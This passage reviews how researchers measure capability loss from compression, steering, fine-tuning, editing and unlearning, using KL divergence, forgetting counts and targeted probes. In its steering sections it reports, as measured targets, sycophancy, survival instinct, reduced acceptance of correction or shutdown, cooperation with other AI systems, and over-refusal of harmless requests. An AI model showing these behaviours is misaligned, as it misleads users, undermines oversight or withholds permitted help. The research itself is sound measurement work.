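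The near equality of the flip rate and total variation needs a further assumption. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and the share of positions per unit of logit lead is a constant ρ. If the leader's logit advantage *g* shifts up or down by a small amount Δ, its probability σ(*g*) changes by about σ′(*g*)Δ, which is the total variation at that position. As *g* runs from zero to infinity, σ(*g*) rises from ½ to 1, so the mean total variation over all positions is ρΔ/2. A flip happens only if the shift goes against the leader and the lead is smaller than Δ. If half of the shifts go against the leader, the flip rate is also ρΔ/2.

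In compressed models, almost exactly half of the shifts at close positions went against the leader, as random noise would produce. Steering deliberately pushes in one direction. By the same reasoning, a steering vector that shifted against the leader at every close position would produce about two flips per unit of total variation, and one that always favoured the leader would produce none. Felicio did not test fine-tuning or adapters and warns against assuming the ratio holds for them.

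### Whether a more distant model is a worse one

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL can substitute for benchmark scores. They ranked 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model, and separately 41 of Devstral, a coding model, by KL on Wikipedia text and by average score on coding, mathematics, tool use and other tasks. A correlation near −1 between KL and average score would mean that the versions closest to the original scored best.

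| Versions included | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 versions) | −0.86 (41) |
| Those with low KL | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Those with at least 99% of the original's score | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |
| Those with at least 97.5% of the original's score | −0.55 (24) | −0.47 (26) |

The strong overall correlation comes mostly from badly damaged versions. Among versions that stayed close to the original model, KL divergence was of little or no use for predicting which scored better. The result was much the same for 14 distance measures, including perplexity ratios and the share of top-ranked tokens that didn't change.

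The second row is weak evidence by itself, because Nikolić and colleagues set the KL limit where the correlation stopped being significant. The third row avoids that circularity, but it includes only versions with nearly equal scores, and small differences between scores are largely sampling error. With about 20 versions in each group, a moderate correlation could go undetected, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that the true correlation may not be zero. Still, a developer who can accept only a small loss of capability has to choose among versions at the low end of the range.

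Their explanation uses the same counts as McNemar's test. Let *f* be the share of changed results that are gains, *c*/(*b* + *c*). Then

change in score = (*b* + *c*)/*n* × (2*f* − 1)

The first factor is the amount of disagreement and the second is its direction. Among the near-original versions, KL correlated with the number of changed results (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but not significantly with *f* for either model. Across all versions, though, *f* fell as KL rose, because large disturbances usually do harm.

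KL did no better than chance at choosing between models on individual prompts. Nikolić and colleagues looked at coding problems that exactly one of two Qwen versions had solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that had solved it only 42–49% of the time. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a model's output can differ from the original's and still be correct.

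The flip rate has the same limitation. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B at a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K problems. The flip rates were nearly equal, but one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. These two models would appear at almost the same point on a cost curve with any of the three distances on its capability axis.

### What a small distance rules out

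A very small KL is more informative than a moderate one. Helcig and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. Every model kept its original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01. Above that threshold, mathematics and code were more sensitive than retrieval. This is compatible with the Qwen and Devstral results, because a small enough KL can show that a model is probably intact even if KL cannot rank the intact models.

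The 0.01 figure comes from noise spread over all the weights, but an edit or a steering vector may concentrate its effect on a few tokens. KL is averaged over tokens, as perplexity is, so if 1% of tokens have a KL of 0.5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.005, half the apparent limit.

The distance between two models puts only a weak limit on how much their test scores can differ. On a test scored from 0 to 1, the average score can't change by more than the total variation between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMS* (2026) uses to derive a bound of this kind for fine-tuned models, puts total variation at no more than √(KL/2). For a one-token answer, a KL of 0.01 therefore allows a change of up to 7 percentage points. KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so 200 tokens at 0.01 each give a KL of 2 nats and a bound of 100 points, the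 full range of the score. The bound also covers only the prompts used to measure the distance.

### When some of the change is intended

The evidence so far comes from compression and random noise. A compressed model should behave exactly like the original, so any distance is unwanted, but a steering vector is meant to change the model's behavior, so a distance of zero means it has failed.

For the poetry chatbot, every frank verdict would raise KL on prompts that contain poems. If researchers plotted this KL on the capability axis, they would be counting the intended change as a loss of capability. KL on arithmetic problems or history questions would capture only unintended change, though some of that might be harmless rewording. Distance therefore belongs on the capability axis only if researchers measure it on off-target prompts.

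The distance between a modified model and the original does not show what the modification was for. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts. The median distance was 0.40 bits per byte between a fine-tuned model and its base, and 0.44 between a model and its 8-bit copy, even though fine-tuning had usually taught the model something and compression had only made it smaller.

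Their figures are also hard to reconcile with those from other studies. For 4-bit copies, they give a median of 0.49 bits per byte. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.4 nats per token, more than ten times the median of 0.108 that Felicio found for models rounded to 4 bits. The models, texts and estimation methods all differ, so we can't simply apply a KL budget from one paper to another.

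A more useful number for an intervention compares the unwanted distance with the wanted one. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained a model on several tasks in turn and measured after each stage how far its predictions had moved on every task. Dividing the average KL on the other tasks by the KL on the task just trained gives a ratio near zero if the change stayed where it belonged, and near one if it spread evenly. Evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights, had a ratio 2.34 times that of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For the chatbot, the equivalent would be KL on arithmetic divided by KL on poems. (Researchers can also use KL to set different interventions to equal strength before comparing them.)

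### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Fine-tuning research offers the closest test of whether distance predicts lost ability when some change is intended. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities after training on a new task. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from elsewhere, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

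To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognize items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on forward KL, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The other candidates did worse:

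| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |

They also tested the relationship by changing KL directly. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so they could calculate which of the many correct sets of labels kept the network closest to the original. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. That is better evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a toy network. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

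KL is the better predictor here, the opposite of Felicio's result. One study tested how well distance predicts flips on the text where it was measured, and the other tested how well it predicts lost accuracy on a different task. KL may also work better for large changes, because it keeps rising as a model stops using options it once used, while total variation levels off toward its maximum of 1.

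Some later work treats the relationship as established. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, assumes it in a proof about forgetting. But attempts to reproduce it in larger models have found weaker and less consistent results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation was calculated from only six fine-tuned models.

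In the largest of these checks, *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained 27 adapters for one Qwen model on logic, reading and mathematics, then measured reverse KL on the new task and the change in accuracy on five older benchmarks. The rank correlation was only −0.19, where −1 would mean that adapters with higher KL always lost more accuracy. Average accuracy on the older benchmarks never changed by more than 3 points, so these adapters resemble the compressed models that stayed close to the original, among which KL also could not rank quality. Accuracy on a test of following instructions fell by more than the average, by up to 8.3 points, while accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.21.

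Using the total KL for each response instead of the average per token also changed the result, strengthening the correlation to −0.48. Responses averaged 5 tokens for some adapters and 622 for others, and the two measures ranked the adapters quite differently. One adapter had the highest KL per token in the study, 4.10 nats, but a total of only 20.6 nats because its answers were about five tokens long. Another had 0.09 nats per token and a total of 40.4 nats. An intervention that changes response length can therefore look better or worse depending only on which measure is used.

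There is also no obvious reason why KL on a new task should reveal damage to old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it there because a language model has too many earlier abilities to sample, and they say they can't explain why it is linked to forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the KL directly tied to forgetting is the one measured on prompts from the earlier tasks. In its experiments, training on a series of tasks with a method that protects selected weights kept this KL much lower than ordinary reinforcement learning did and retained more of the earlier performance.

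Researchers drawing a cost curve have usually already chosen off-target tasks and can measure KL on the prompts from those tasks. If the tasks have answer keys, researchers can also count the answers that went from right to wrong, which is the part of the distance that qualifies as forgetting.

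## Why averages miss damage confined to a few abilities

Benchmark accuracy is an average over questions, and perplexity and KL divergence are averages over tokens. Averages work well for an intervention that weakens every ability a little, but badly for localized damage, which is a large loss in a few abilities while most stay intact. At strength 3, the poetry chatbot lost 20 points in arithmetic but only 3 on the quiz, because few of the quiz questions are sums. Gains elsewhere can also offset a loss, and lucky guesses can hide part of it.

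### Dilution

If a loss affects only a share *w* of a test, the overall score falls by *w* times the loss. Suppose an intervention reduces a model's accuracy on one 100-question MMLU subject from 70% to 25%, the level of guessing. The model gets 45 fewer of the 14,042 questions right, so its overall score falls by 0.32 points. If all 57 subjects are weighted equally, the fall is 45/57, or 0.79 points. Both falls are within a capability budget of one point.

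A 0.32-point loss is also hard to tell from noise. If 5% of all answers change for unrelated reasons, the full test can reliably detect only losses of about half a point or more. Adding questions in the same proportions would reduce the noise, but the loss would stay at 0.32 points. A 45-point fall in the subject's own score is obvious even with 100 questions.

Perplexity dilutes concentrated damage in the same way. Suppose the loss rises by 3 nats on 0.1% of the tokens in a text, which makes each of them 20 times less likely. The average loss rises by 0.003 nats, which multiplies perplexity by *e*^0.003, a rise of 0.3%. If those tokens are the answers to the few sums in the text, the model may have lost most of its arithmetic. A 15% limit on the rise in perplexity would allow the same damage on 4.7% of the tokens.

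Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, found a milder case in a real project. They trained a series of adapters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for teaching computer science in Chinese, then tested each version on 1,359 multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. With an adapter trained on the model's weak topics, overall accuracy fell 3.75 points, from 70.86% to 67.11%, and accuracy in Computer Networks fell 12.3 points. Computer Networks accounted for 21 of the 51 answers lost, though it had only an eighth of the questions. With eight subjects, the drop in the average was still statistically significant, but the same 21 answers would lower a full MMLU score by only 0.15 points.

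The project's usual measures had made this adapter look better. On 120 questions about the weak topics, it got the highest rating from the judge model, 2.68 out of 5 against a baseline of 2.35, and its wording came closest to the reference answers. On the 1,359 test questions, the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct letter) improved from 2.03 to 1.02 even though accuracy fell. The original model had been badly overconfident, so lower confidence alone could improve the loss.

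The one warning came from 60 general questions that went beyond the adapter's training topics, on which the judge's rating fell from 3.70 to 3.48. But it would have been hard to guess where the damage was. The adapter that the project deployed lost 4.1 points in machine learning, even though that subject had the most training examples.

### Gains that offset losses

Fine-tuning often improves some abilities while it damages others. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, separately on each of seven tasks. They tested the 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks outside the training task and counted a benchmark as damaged if its score fell by at least 3 points. Thirteen of the 14 models had at least one damaged benchmark. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points, 55 rose by at least 3 points, and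 41 changed by less than 3 points.

Because gains were so common, the nine-benchmark average rose in 11 of the 13 damaged models. This is what happened to Llama after training on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 72.2 | 55.2 | −17.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8 | 68.5 | −9.3 |
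| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 42.0 | 37.2 | −4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 75.4 | 74.6 | −0.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.9 | 62.2 | +0.3 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 50.3 | 52.4 | +2.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.1 | 59.4 | +3.3 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 34.7 | 52.3 | +17.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 33.6 | 54.3 | +20.7 |
| Average | 56.0 | 57.3 | +1.3 |

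The average rose by 1.3 points although the model lost nearly a quarter of its score on math word problems. The gains may not reflect new knowledge. Yes-or-no questions are unlikely to have taught the model much about MMLU's 57 subjects, and 34.7% is a low starting score. Training on short answers more probably helped the model respond in the format that the scoring required. If so, points that the original model had lost because of its answer format made up for points that the new model lost in mathematics.

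The largest single loss came from training Qwen on medical exam questions. Medical accuracy rose from 63.1% to 75.3%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Four of the nine benchmarks improved, but the average over all nine fell by 7.6 points, which looks like a moderate general decline.

The medical gain did not require this loss. When Abro and Tahir averaged the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model, GSM8K accuracy recovered to 85.9% and medical accuracy stayed at 75.4%. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights gave 90.2% on GSM8K and 73.2% on the medical questions.

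An average also leaves out anything that none of its benchmarks test. Qwen's average rose by 7.3 points after training on WikiQA, a question-answering task. But on a separate test of harmless requests that look dangerous, it wholly or partly refused 15.6%, up from 2.8%.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern across a wider range of abilities. They trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. They grouped the measurements by what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. Models whose average change was close to zero often had substantial losses in particular areas, especially robustness, default behaviour and multi-turn conversations. The changes within groups differed from the overall averages at *p* < 0.01, so chance is an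 unlikely explanation, but the *p*-value doesn't measure how large the differences were.

In one of their examples, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on an instruction-following test after legal training, but lost 16.4% on multilingual tasks. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a 16.4% loss would turn a score of 80 into about 67.

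Thede and colleagues also found that different abilities tend not to change together. Across models and training methods, the median absolute correlation between the changes in two abilities was only 0.21, and just 5% of pairs were strongly correlated. A good result on one ability is therefore weak evidence about another, so one broad benchmark can't reliably stand in for the rest.

Thede and colleagues found that some models wrote much shorter answers after training. They leave users to judge whether this is damage; a law firm, for example, might prefer shorter answers. Losses in competence are clearer evidence of damage. After supervised training on legal answers, the Llama models lost 4.3% on general knowledge and skills but as much as 29.4% on multilingual tasks.

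Averages can hide localized improvements too, which matters for the behaviour axis. Zhang and Fan trained an adapter on corrections for 39 questions that an earlier version had answered badly. A judge preferred the new answers to those questions by 22 to 9, but over all 176 questions the result was 69 to 71. On the other 137 questions, the new adapter must have lost more comparisons than it won. (The 22 to 9 is flattering, because a few of the training examples were nearly the same as test questions.)

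### Lucky guesses

Besides shrinking the losses that a multiple-choice test shows, guessing makes individual answers change when the model's knowledge hasn't. Suppose a model takes a test of 300 questions with four options each, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 220 | 180 |
| Guesses right | 20 | 30 |
| Guesses wrong | 60 | 90 |
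| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |

The model has forgotten 40 answers, but it guesses 10 of them correctly.

The model could only guess on the other 80 questions, and it got 20 right and 60 wrong on the first test. If it guesses again on the second test, 15 of those 20 right answers become wrong and 15 of the 60 wrong answers become right. In total, 15 answers go from wrong to right and 45 go from right to wrong, but only 30 of those 45 reflect lost knowledge.

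### Counting the answers that were lost

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that accounts for both cancellation and guessing. They argue that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so forgetting should be counted question by question. Their raw measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They count gains separately, so gains can't offset losses.

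They then subtract the changes expected from guessing. Let *a*₀ be the accuracy before, *a*₁ the accuracy after and *k* the number of options. The expected share is

(1 − *a*₀)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*₁)

The first factor estimates how many questions the model originally guessed right. With four options, a random guess is right one time in four, so there should be one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. The second factor is the share of questions the model gets wrong afterwards. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the measure is zero.

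Take a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test with no gains. The raw measure is 10%. The estimated share of lucky guesses is 0.20/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying by 0.30 gives 2%. Chance-corrected forgetting is therefore 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

The correction is only approximate. In the 300-question example, 15 lucky guesses (5% of the test) turned into wrong answers, but the formula subtracts only 2%. This is because it multiplies by the overall error rate of 30%, whereas a fresh guess among four options fails 75% of the time. The formula also leaves out the 10 forgotten answers that the model happened to guess right. These two errors nearly cancel here, so the formula's result, 15% − 2% = 13%, is close to the 13.3% of answers the model had forgotten. With other numbers, they would not cancel as closely.

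For the formula, Harmon and colleagues also assume that a model guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Real models don't guess this way. A model may rule out two options, or choose the same wrong answer both times. In the example with no gains, the guesses can't have been independent, because independent guesses would have turned some wrong answers into right ones.

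Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training, using 12 benchmarks divided into almost 100 subjects. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 received further training on code, the change in average accuracy suggested little forgetting, while counting lost answers question by question showed a moderate amount. Part of that difference is guaranteed, since the number of answers lost can never be smaller than the net fall. Knowing where the losses occurred is more informative. Training models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, but forgetting was highest in general knowledge and culture, and mathematics improved greatly. The culture group is narrow, with only one task about sports and one about film recommendations.

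Zhang and Fan's results also look different when counted by question. The adapter they deployed lost 135 correct answers and gained 95, so the net loss of 40 answers, or 2.9 points, leaves out more than two thirds of the losses. Another adapter, which they trained from scratch on checked data, lost 50 correct answers and gained 49, so its accuracy was almost the same as the original model's. Whether those 50 losses count as forgetting depends on how easily answers change without any loss of knowledge.

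### Answers that change without damage

Random sampling can also inflate the count of lost answers. Harmon and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Suppose that, for a fifth of the questions, the original model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Between two runs without any intervention, 5% of all answers would then go from right to wrong. If accuracy were 80% in both runs, the chance correction would remove only 1.3 of those 5 percentage points. A null test on the original model, like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument*, would show how many of the lost answers are due to sampling noise.

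The other studies mostly avoided this problem. Abro and Tahir always took the most probable token, but their scores still varied by about a point between runs. Zhang and Fan scored answers by letter, which involves no sampling.

Even then, a tiny shift can change an answer when two options are almost equally probable. Such shifts should cause about as many losses as gains, as with the 50 losses and 49 gains. An excess of losses over gains, concentrated in one subject, is better evidence of damage than the number of losses alone.

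### False alarms from many small tests

Splitting a benchmark into subjects makes localized damage visible, but it also makes it more likely that some score will drop by chance. Suppose an intervention does no harm, and 10% of the answers in each of MMLU's 57 subjects change at random. With 100 questions per subject, the standard error of each subject's score change is 3.2 points. The worst of the 57 subjects would then typically appear to lose about 7 points, so a drop of that size in a subject singled out after seeing the results would not be evidence of damage.

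One way to guard against this is to divide the usual 5% false-alarm rate by the number of subjects. A subject's score would then have to change by about 10.5 points to count as significant. Smaller losses would not count, but the fall from 70% to 25% easily would.

Abro and Tahir's threshold of 3 points is less strict, and 19 of their 30 drops were between 3 and 10 points. But their benchmarks had 500 to 2,000 questions each, so if 20% of the answers had changed at random on every benchmark, only two or three of the 126 results would have fallen by 3 points or more. Chance could therefore explain a few of the small drops, but not all 30 drops, and not the 11 that were larger than 10 points. They trained each model only once, so a second run might lower scores on different benchmarks.

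The loss in Computer Networks is also hard to attribute to chance. Suppose 35 of the 171 answers changed, with 28 lost and 7 gained, for the reported net loss of 21. A set of 35 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about once in 2,000 tries, or about once in 250 after allowing for the eight subjects. The deployed adapter lost 10.5 points in the same subject, but the two adapters share some of their training, so its loss is not independent confirmation.

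### Lost knowledge or a failed answer

Some answers are wrong because of their format rather than a lack of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found many such cases when they read individual responses. Models trained on code sometimes followed a simple factual answer with a program, or put the answer inside Python code. Others replied with a number when the prompt asked for the letter beside it.

Models trained further on code or mathematics seemed to forget a great deal when Harmon and colleagues used an ordinary chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format. Harmon and colleagues therefore say that their measure may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

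A score well below the guessing level is a strong sign that something other than lost ability is causing failures. After Abro and Tahir trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen on Winogrande, a task about what pronouns refer to, the model scored 6.1% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. A model that had only lost the ability would still score about 25%, so most of the failures must have another cause, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

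The collapse on GSM8K may also be partly of this kind. The medically trained Qwen model solved 1.1% of GSM8K's school-level word problems but 26.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500, which are generally harder. A model that had lost its arithmetic should have failed on both. The two tests used different prompts, and the GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples, so the model may have responded badly to that format. But its MATH-500 score had also halved, from 53.2%, so the GSM8K prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

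Zhang and Fan avoid one form of this problem by comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters. The adapter with the 3.75-point loss put 85.1% of its probability on those letters, down from 100%, but that drop did not itself lower the score. The adapter might still have become worse at matching answers to letters.

A correct answer surrounded by code may be as useless to a user as a wrong one, so both kinds of failure belong on the capability axis. But a clearer prompt may fix a format problem, while lost knowledge requires a different intervention or more training. A format problem is also poor evidence that the target behaviour and the damaged ability share mechanisms inside the model. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of failure by reporting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and by repeating the test with a second prompt wherever a score has dropped sharply.

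## Held-out task suites and targeted probes

Localized damage shows up only in tests of the damaged abilities, so researchers have to choose which abilities to test. A held-out suite is a set of tasks that were not used to build or tune the intervention, and it usually covers many kinds of ability. A targeted probe tests one ability that researchers suspect the intervention has damaged. For the poetry chatbot, a suite might include translation, coding and reading comprehension, while a probe might check whether the chatbot now criticizes good poems too.

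A suite can miss localized damage because it samples only part of what a model can do. Suppose a model has 100 abilities and an intervention has ruined five of them. A suite that tests ten abilities at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five, and a suite that tests 30 has an 84% chance. A probe that tests one suspected ability can find the damage with far fewer questions if the suspicion is right, but it gives no information about the other 99.

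### Facts near an edited fact

Probes are standard in editing research because facts similar to the edited one are the obvious place to look for damage. CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, includes "neighbourhood" prompts for this purpose. If an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the neighbourhood prompts are about other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the model gives the right answer (French) a higher probability than the edit's new answer (English). ROME seemed to do little harm on this test. GPT-J scored 0.83 before editing and 0.79 afterwards.

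*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) showed that the test was too easy. The test's prompts never mention the edited subject, but ROME stores the new fact under a key for that subject, so the edit has the most effect when the subject appears in the text. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a small GPT-2 model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt first mentioned the Louvre. The score also compares only two answers, so it doesn't reflect that the same edit made related words such as "Vatican" more probable.

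Their harder version, CounterFact+, states the edit before each neighbourhood prompt. The model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". The scores for GPT-J were:

| Model | Original test | Edit stated first | Gap to unedited, original | Gap to unedited, edit stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – | – |
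| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder test, probably because a sentence that ends in "English" makes "English" a more likely answer to the next question. The damage from an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts, and for ROME that gap grew from 0.04 to 0.30. The ranking also changed, with MEMIT scoring best on the original test and fine-tuning limited to small changes in one layer's weights scoring best on the harder one. Fine-tuning was worse at giving the new fact when the question was rephrased, so this result doesn't make it the better editor.

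Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which reflects changes in any token's probability, on both sets of prompts. Stating the edit first raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning. The absolute values look wrong. ROME's was 0.000018, more than a thousand times too small for the probability shifts the paper reports, perhaps because the code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. Such an error would not affect the ratios.

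### Subjects near an unlearned one

Unlearning needs similar probes, but it is harder to separate the knowledge that should be removed from the knowledge that should remain. A model trained to forget virology should still be able to answer questions about immunology and cell biology. Some knowledge, such as how vaccines work, belongs to both virology and immunology, so losing it could count as success or as damage. Researchers therefore have to decide before training which questions belong to the removed subject.

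Researchers can test subjects at increasing distances from the one an intervention targets, such as immunology, the rest of biology, and history, and report each result separately, because the damage can differ a lot between groups. In *PreUnlearn*, accuracy fell about three times as much on one group of accidentally affected passages as on another. A single score for retained knowledge would have hidden this difference.

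The flaw in the original neighbourhood test probably matters here too. An unlearned model might answer a chemistry question correctly but fail when the prompt also includes a sentence that mentions a virus. Asking each question with and without that sentence, before and after unlearning, would reveal this.

### Behaviours near a steered one

Steering usually targets a behaviour instead of a fact, so its neighbours are related behaviours. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide tests for side effects into tests of general ability, of closely related behaviours, and of the robustness of those behaviours when the inputs change. Of the twelve earlier steering studies they reviewed, eight tested general ability or fluency, two tested related behaviours, and none tested robustness.

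They applied all three tests to five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The steering was meant either to make overcautious models answer harmless questions they had wrongly refused, or to make models rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. With a few exceptions, steering preserved general ability and, under ordinary conditions, the related behaviours: the models still refused harmful requests and still answered from memory when there was no document. But both behaviours became less reliable on inputs designed to mislead the model, so the standard checks alone would have made the steering look more precise than it was.

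Goyal and Daumé suggest that the first case occurs because disguised harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones, so steering toward answering harmless requests affects both. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer in one model, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviours. They steered three models on refusal, hallucination or social bias, and measured the change on the rest of a collection of 18 datasets. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percentage points on average. Scores for social behaviours (such as flattering users or prolonging conversations) and for moral and political judgements moved by more than 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5 on the other two models. A capability axis made up of reasoning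 tests would have missed most of these changes.

The reasoning result may understate the harm, though. It comes from two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, and small models often score so close to chance on GPQA that their scores can barely fall. The side effects also varied by model. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left on Gemma-2-2B and to the right on Llama-3.1-8B, so finding no side effect on one model is weak evidence that another has none.

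### Freezing the settings before the final test

Choosing a setting because it did well on a test makes that test weaker evidence about the setting. Raj therefore separated selection from confirmation. The study covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and cooperation with other AI systems.

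For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer at which steering changed it most, without looking at capability. Raj then used the budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag to choose one of four strengths, or zero, for each direction of steering. This gave 56 settings per budget, which Raj froze and tested on new questions, both about the behaviour and from the same three benchmarks. A setting passed if its behavioural gain was clearly above zero and it stayed within the budget on every benchmark.

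| Budget (points) | Nonzero settings (of 56) | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the strictest budget, which allowed a one-point loss, most failures were on capability. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 stayed within one point on all three benchmarks. The other 15 did not necessarily do more than one point of damage. With only 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, most harmless settings would also fail the one-point test, and Raj acknowledges that this may partly explain the low survival rate. Results also differed by model, with four of Mistral's five nonzero settings surviving the one-point budget and none of Llama 2's three.

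The new questions tested whether the chosen settings had done well only by chance. Raj also tested whether the three benchmarks could represent other abilities, by running the settings from the three-point budget on two tasks not used in selection. On average, GSM8K scores fell by about 10 points, and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%. Both losses tended to be larger when the steering was stronger relative to the model's activations.

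The GSM8K drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings, but this is poor evidence that the other 42 did no harm. With 64 questions and a fifth of the answers changing, a drop had to reach about 11 points to be clear, which is more than the average loss. Steering may have hurt GSM8K more than the three protected benchmarks because the model had to write out a solution while steering acted on every token. On the protected benchmarks, it only had to assign probabilities to given answers.

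Raj also checked whether the behavioural gains carried over to free text. A judge model scored responses to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering toward refusal did not increase it, and hallucination rose slightly whichever way the model was steered. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

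Free-text responses also revealed a failure that a two-option test cannot detect. In two of Llama 3.1's steered conditions, 12 of 48 responses had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those prompts before judging, which kept the comparisons fair but left the failures out of the behaviour scores. A cost curve should count these failures on the capability axis.

### SteerScope and its fifteen measures

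Raj studied one steering method in depth. Yang and colleagues used SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures, to compare 23 methods (including LoRA and full fine-tuning) on two Gemma-2 models. One measure covers concept expression, eleven cover the side effects shown on their cost curves, and three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

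The eleven side-effect measures include fluency, relevance, MMLU, easy mathematics, language understanding, instruction following and truthfulness. Two others are bias scores from BBQ, and the last two count the harmful requests the model answers and the harmless ones it refuses. Yang and colleagues divide the change in each measure by that measure's range, then take the plain average. A result of 0.10 means the model lost 10% of a measure's range on average.

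No activation steering method beat the best prompting baseline on both axes, but some produced stronger concept expression than prompting did, with larger side effects. For example, the all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with average side effects of 0.12.

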